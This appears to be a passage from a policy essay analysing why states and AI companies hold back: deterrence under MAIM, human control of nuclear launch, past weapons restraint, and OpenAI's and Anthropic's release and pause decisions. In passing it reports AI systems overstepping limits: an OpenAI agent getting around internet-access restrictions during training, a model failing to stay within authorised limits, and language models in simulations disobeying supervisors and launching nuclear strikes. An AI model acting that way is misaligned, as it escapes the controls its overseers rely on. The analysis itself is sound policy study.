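For the second premise, Delaney weighs China's wish to survive as an independent power against its fear of escalation. China's long-range missiles apparently can't deliver a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear, so even a conventional attack on a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear war. He also notes that physical strikes on civilian AI projects fall far outside accepted behaviour between states at peace, whereas cyberattacks are already common. Chinese restraint would count as deterrence if it came from fear of escalation, but not if it came from respect for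 a norm. The players in RAND's wargames who favoured sabotage despite the risk of retaliation were playing Americans, so their choices are weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

He also objects that AI progress has no obvious red line. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Defenders can answer that vague threats also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down an intruding drone or jet, but Delaney thinks Russia would intrude more if it knew that no NATO country ever would. China could also make its limits clear by starting with small acts of sabotage.

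As Delaney defines the second premise, it holds only if China actually attacks, so the 25 per cent is not an estimate of how often the threat alone would work. He recognises that an American government expecting to back down might never visibly race, but multiplying the three numbers leaves that possibility out. That possibility matters most for general deterrence, because it would leave no attack to record.

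### How little a quiet record can show

Covert sabotage might never come to light. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training a model are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which helps an attacker go unnoticed. This makes sabotage easier, but it also weakens the deterrent. They say each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, and a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rival's readiness. China could slow a project through small attacks that nobody recognised, but it could not communicate a red line that way.

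The detection-adjusted bound shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose rivals learned on four occasions in 2025 and 2026 that a project had crossed an important capability threshold, and a thorough search found no sabotage on any of them. With so few occasions, the upper bound on the chance of sabotage each time requires the exact formula, (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))/*d*, where *n* is the number of occasions and *d* is the share of attacks that come to light.

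| Number of occasions | Bound if all attacks come to light | If half do | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | No bound | No bound |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No bound |
| 24 | 12% | 23% | No bound |

Even if every attack would be detected, four occasions with no known attack are consistent with a rival that attacks about half the time. If only one attack in ten is detected, a rival that attacked on all four occasions would have a 66 per cent chance of leaving no known incident. At that detection rate, even a rival that attacked in every month of the two years would have an 8 per cent chance of leaving none. All these figures assume that the occasions are independent.

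Physical strikes are much easier to detect and need a separate bound, so a quiet record is better evidence about missiles than about tampering.

Even perfect detection of sabotage would not show why a rival held back. If there has been no sabotage, the chance of finding none is 100 per cent whether the rival was deterred, saw no danger or respected a norm. For example, an analyst might start with a 15 per cent probability that the threat of retaliation deterred the rival, a 10 per cent probability that one secret attack took place, and a 75 per cent probability of other kinds of restraint. If 30 per cent of attacks come to light, finding none raises the probability of deterrence only to about 15.5 per cent. Evidence that distinguishes between the causes of restraint has to come from the behaviour of developers and governments.

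### Signs that restraint should leave

Developers who fear sabotage are likely to protect their projects, hide them or slow them down. Governments that rely on the threat of sabotage are likely to say what would trigger it, and both are likely to have planning papers. Some of these signs have appeared, but mostly for other reasons.

| Sign | What is known | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed or protected data centres | Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground, and the UAE is revising the plan for its AI campus | War |
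| Secrecy | AI Frontiers described security at American laboratories as lax in 2025, with some signs of improvement | Protection from thieves and competitors |
| Declared red lines | Iran has named American technology companies and Stargate UAE as possible targets, but not for reaching a level of AI capability | War |
| Slowed projects | By September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease for the Emirati campus | War, cost |
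| Internal plans | Hendrycks and colleagues cite American plans against China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, not a plan against an AI project | Routine military planning |

The Emirati campus comes closest to what MAIM predicts. The UAE planned a 5-gigawatt complex with OpenAI as its first tenant. After the Iranian attacks, the government began to reconsider how and where to build it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that officials have discussed underground sites and drone defences, and that OpenAI's deal appears to have stalled.

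Here the danger of attack has changed an AI project that no missile had hit. But Iran threatened the campus during a war with the United States, apparently not out of fear that OpenAI would build a superintelligence there. OpenAI can also look for computing power elsewhere, which would move its work without slowing it. This is better classed as restraint from physical risk and cost than as evidence for MAIM.

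The location of new data centres is an ambiguous sign. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to agree not to fortify them. A remote, undefended site would therefore suggest that a government accepts MAIM, while burying a site would suggest that the government hopes to escape it. But companies also choose remote sites for cheap land and electricity, so an analyst would need planning documents to know whether fear of sabotage influenced the choice.

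Documents would be the best evidence for both kinds of restraint. A company's board might record that it had postponed a training run because it feared a Chinese attack. A minister might reject a plan to sabotage an American project and record expected retaliation as the reason. A military plan without a recorded reason for rejecting it would prove little. Delaney recommends that governments favouring MAIM prepare contingency plans for halting a rival's AI development, and if they follow his advice, such plans will exist whether or not anyone intends to use them.

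## Worked case: military systems not fielded and AI models not released

Some restraint is public, unlike a decision against sabotage. Presidents promise that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, and AI companies announce that they are holding back a model. The motives for this restraint are harder to establish, because the actor usually gives a flattering reason and may have had others.

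### Human control over nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed more narrowly that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Congress wrote a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes.

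The Lima statement did not define human control or provide a way to check it. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) still described it in June 2026 as a valuable first step. According to Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and also that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version is much looser. Neither appears in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*; "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control (Rediff,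 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Nuclear-armed states are less willing to accept such a rule from others. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that the three Western powers objected because the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to a "global governance regime", after supporting a similar one in 2024. The votes are therefore better evidence of governments' views on UN oversight than of any plan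 to automate a launch.

The promises are also weak evidence of restraint, because a government gives up nothing by renouncing a move it never wanted to make. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The promises also permit a good deal. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes AI entering the systems that predict an enemy launch. An officer who trusts a false warning from such a system would still control the decision, but only formally.

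### Fear of a rival, or distrust of the machine

A rival could respond to an automated launch system by automating its own forces or by planning to strike earlier in a crisis. Fear of either response could deter a government from automating, but only if it expected the rival to find out. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable test exists for AI, so a government could probably automate part of its command system without provoking a response. If it still holds back, the reason is more likely to be domestic than fear of how a rival would respond.

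Doubt about reliability is one such reason. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A modern system that learned from data would have a further weakness, because its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks. Fujimoto and Benz also cite tests of 12 language models in simulations, where some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

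Military culture supports the same conclusion. The United States considered flying its B-21 nuclear bomber without a crew and decided not to. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was in charge of the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. The B-21 decision is the nearest thing to a dropped move in the American record, and Rand's explanation did not mention a Russian response. But one general's remark can't establish why the government made that decision.

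Law explains less of the restraint, because the 2025 defence act states a policy and a Senate bill to prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, is still a proposal. Cost could matter if testing the software thoroughly enough were very expensive, but there is little public evidence on this. For the United States, distrust of the technology and the wish to keep control explain the restraint better than fear of a rival does.

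### Horowitz's argument about second-strike forces

Fear of a rival may even push a government towards automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) ties this to a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Automation could make retaliation faster and more certain, but it could also cause a launch by mistake. A state that is confident its forces would survive has little reason to accept that risk, while one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike has much more to gain from the extra speed. Horowitz therefore expects confident states to integrate AI less dangerously.

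This example uses invented numbers. A government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years, and it values being able to retaliate against one at 100. Automation would raise its chance of being able to retaliate from 90 to 95 per cent, an expected gain of 0.02 × 0.05 × 100, or 0.1. Automation also brings a 0.5 per cent risk of an accidental launch, which the government values at −100, so the expected loss is 0.005 × 100, or 0.5. Automating would therefore leave the government 0.4 worse off.

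| Present chance of being able to retaliate | Net result with a 0.5% accident risk | Net result with a 1% accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 40% | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Suppose that a rival gets better at finding hidden missiles, and the government's chance of being able to retaliate drops from 90 to 60 per cent. With the lower accident risk, it now has a reason to automate. With the higher one, it still holds back. Restraint thus depends on both the rival and the machine, and an analyst who looks at only one of them may misjudge the cause. (The example leaves out the possibility that more certain retaliation would make an attack less likely, which would strengthen the case for automating.)

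Horowitz contrasts the caution of senior American officials with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, and suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system also seems to fit this pattern. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. But it did not use AI in the modern sense, and experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz says that the evidence needed to settle the question does not exist yet.

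Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is a small sample but may be enough to test a prediction. Suppose researchers eventually learn that exactly three have automated their systems dangerously: Russia, North Korea and Pakistan. If all nine had been equally likely, the chance of getting those three would be 1 in 84. But Russia's interest was already known when Horowitz wrote, so Russia should not count as a successful prediction. The chance that the other two, of the remaining eight, would be North Korea and Pakistan is 1 in 28, or about 4 per cent.

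Even that result would not show that vulnerability was the cause. Horowitz also argues that autocrats may want automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which predicts much the same for Russia and North Korea. Countries for which the two explanations make different predictions would be a better test. China is an autocracy whose nuclear forces are becoming harder to destroy. Horowitz's main argument predicts that it will lose interest in automation as this happens, while distrust of soldiers predicts no such change. Britain is a democracy with a small submarine force that must pass through known chokepoints. If rivals learned to track those submarines and Britain then automated, vulnerability would be the better explanation.

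Testing this requires evidence of what governments do with their command systems, such as budgets, test records and the minutes of modernisation reviews. Public positions are a poor substitute. The United States and North Korea took the same side in the UN vote, although their forces differ greatly in how likely they are to survive an attack.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

There is less restraint to explain with weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't ban such weapons. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.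 If the Shenzhen understanding covers only the start of a major operation, it is compatible with both plans, because a commander could approve the operation and let the machines choose individual targets.

Votes on these weapons suggest that fear of a rival makes some governments less willing to accept limits. Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed a 2024 UN resolution on them, and 15 countries abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The abstainers included Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and they neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Human Rights Watch also reports that many of the countries that withheld support were investing heavily in these weapons, so they may have been protecting their own programmes.

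### Weapons that governments held back in the past

Older cases can help because more evidence is available. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states and scientists have held back more technologies than people tend to assume. In an earlier article, *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), he used nuclear history to argue that norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. He also warned that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents even when governments promise meaningful human control. His work is a good reason not to assume that every useful weapon gets built, but each case still needs its own explanation.

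The neutron bomb is a small nuclear warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while causing less blast damage than an ordinary one. President Jimmy Carter postponed its production in April 1978. Deterrence may explain this, because Brezhnev had warned that Moscow would respond if the weapon came to Western Europe. But many Europeans had also protested against the bomb, and West Germany did not want to be the only country on the continent to accept it. Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981, although the Soviet Union was no less able to respond than in 1978, which favours politics over deterrence as the explanation. However, Carter had more to lose from angering Moscow, because he was still negotiating a nuclear arms treaty. Reagan kept the finished warheads in the United States, which suggests that European opinion still mattered.

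Anti-satellite weapons are a harder case. In 1985 an American fighter jet destroyed a satellite with a missile. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union kept to its own halt in testing, and the air force cancelled the programme in 1988. The condition shows that legislators cared about the Soviet response, whether as a threat or as part of an informal bargain. Delays and rising costs had also made the missile less attractive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had less reason to fear retaliation but did not revive the programme, probably because it had few enemy satellites to shoot down. Low military value therefore explains the restraint of the 1990s better than deterrence does, but it doesn't explain that of the 1980s, when there were plenty of Soviet satellites.

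Armies have also held back good weapons simply because they distrusted them. Horowitz cites the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. Nobody had threatened to retaliate against the Union for using better rifles. An analyst who sees an army decline a promising AI system should consider such distrust before looking for a threat that deterred it.

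### A model withheld and a promise withdrawn

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had the means and a commercial motive to release the model.

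The response OpenAI expected from competitors is unlikely to be why it waited. The worst Anthropic or Google could do was release better models, and both had just done so or were about to. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Competition gave OpenAI more reason not to wait.

The tests are a better explanation. OpenAI had begun to release an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it made opposite decisions about the two models while facing the same competitors that month. But the risk of government action had also grown between the two decisions. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused much of its work on its most capable models. By the end of the month the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies.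 If OpenAI withheld the model because it feared regulators, it was deterred by its own government, not by a competitor.

Safety is also hard to separate from quality. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. Horowitz makes a similar point about armed forces, which want weapons that work. A company would also rather say that it is being careful than that its product isn't ready. If the company later releases the model, it will have delayed the release rather than dropped it. This happened with GPT-2, which OpenAI partly withheld in 2019 and released in full about nine months later.

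Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy shows competition working against restraint. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version in force since 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). To illustrate the likely reasoning, suppose a pause would prevent 10 units of harm if nobody else built a similarly dangerous model in the meantime, and would set the company back by 4 units. If Anthropic had a long lead, the chance that a competitor would build one during the pause might be 20 per cent, giving an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. Without a lead, the chance might be 80 per cent, giving 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2. The response Anthropic expects from its competitors therefore discourages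 it from pausing, which is the opposite of how a deterrent threat would work.

This argument is also convenient for a company that would rather not pause. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and a desire for revenue would produce the same policy. Its conduct since then is mixed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Those steps were much narrower than a general pause and required it to give up less, so they don't show what it would do if its safeguards fell seriously short. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. That fits the example, since coordination would make a competitor less likely to overtake a company that paused.

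A lead doesn't guarantee restraint either. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was so far ahead of China. He treats the lead as something to protect, whereas Anthropic sees a lead as a chance to slow down for safety.

### Questions that separate the causes

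Each explanation predicts that restraint will vary with something different, so an analyst can ask the same questions of a government and a company.

| Question | What a yes would suggest | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Does restraint weaken when the rival becomes less able to respond? | Deterrence by that rival | American anti-satellite policy after the Soviet collapse |
| Does restraint weaken when the rival becomes stronger or catches up? | Fear of falling behind or of a first strike | Anthropic's pauses with and without a lead; China's command system as its forces become safer |
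| Does it change with test results while the rivals stay the same? | Doubt about safety or reliability | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Does it end when the price falls or the weapon becomes more useful? | Cost or low military value | New reasons to attack satellites |
| Does it change with a new law, leader or investigation? | Law, politics or fear of regulators | The neutron bomb under Carter and Reagan |
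| Does the actor hold back only where the rival can see? | Deterrence by that rival, or concern for reputation | Public promises compared with private work on launch software |

A delay can have more than one cause, so the most useful cases are the ones where only one condition changes. If OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra after the model passed the tests it had failed, while the federal investigation was still open, the test failures would be the better explanation for the delay. If OpenAI released it soon after the investigation closed, with the same test results, fear of regulators would be the better explanation.
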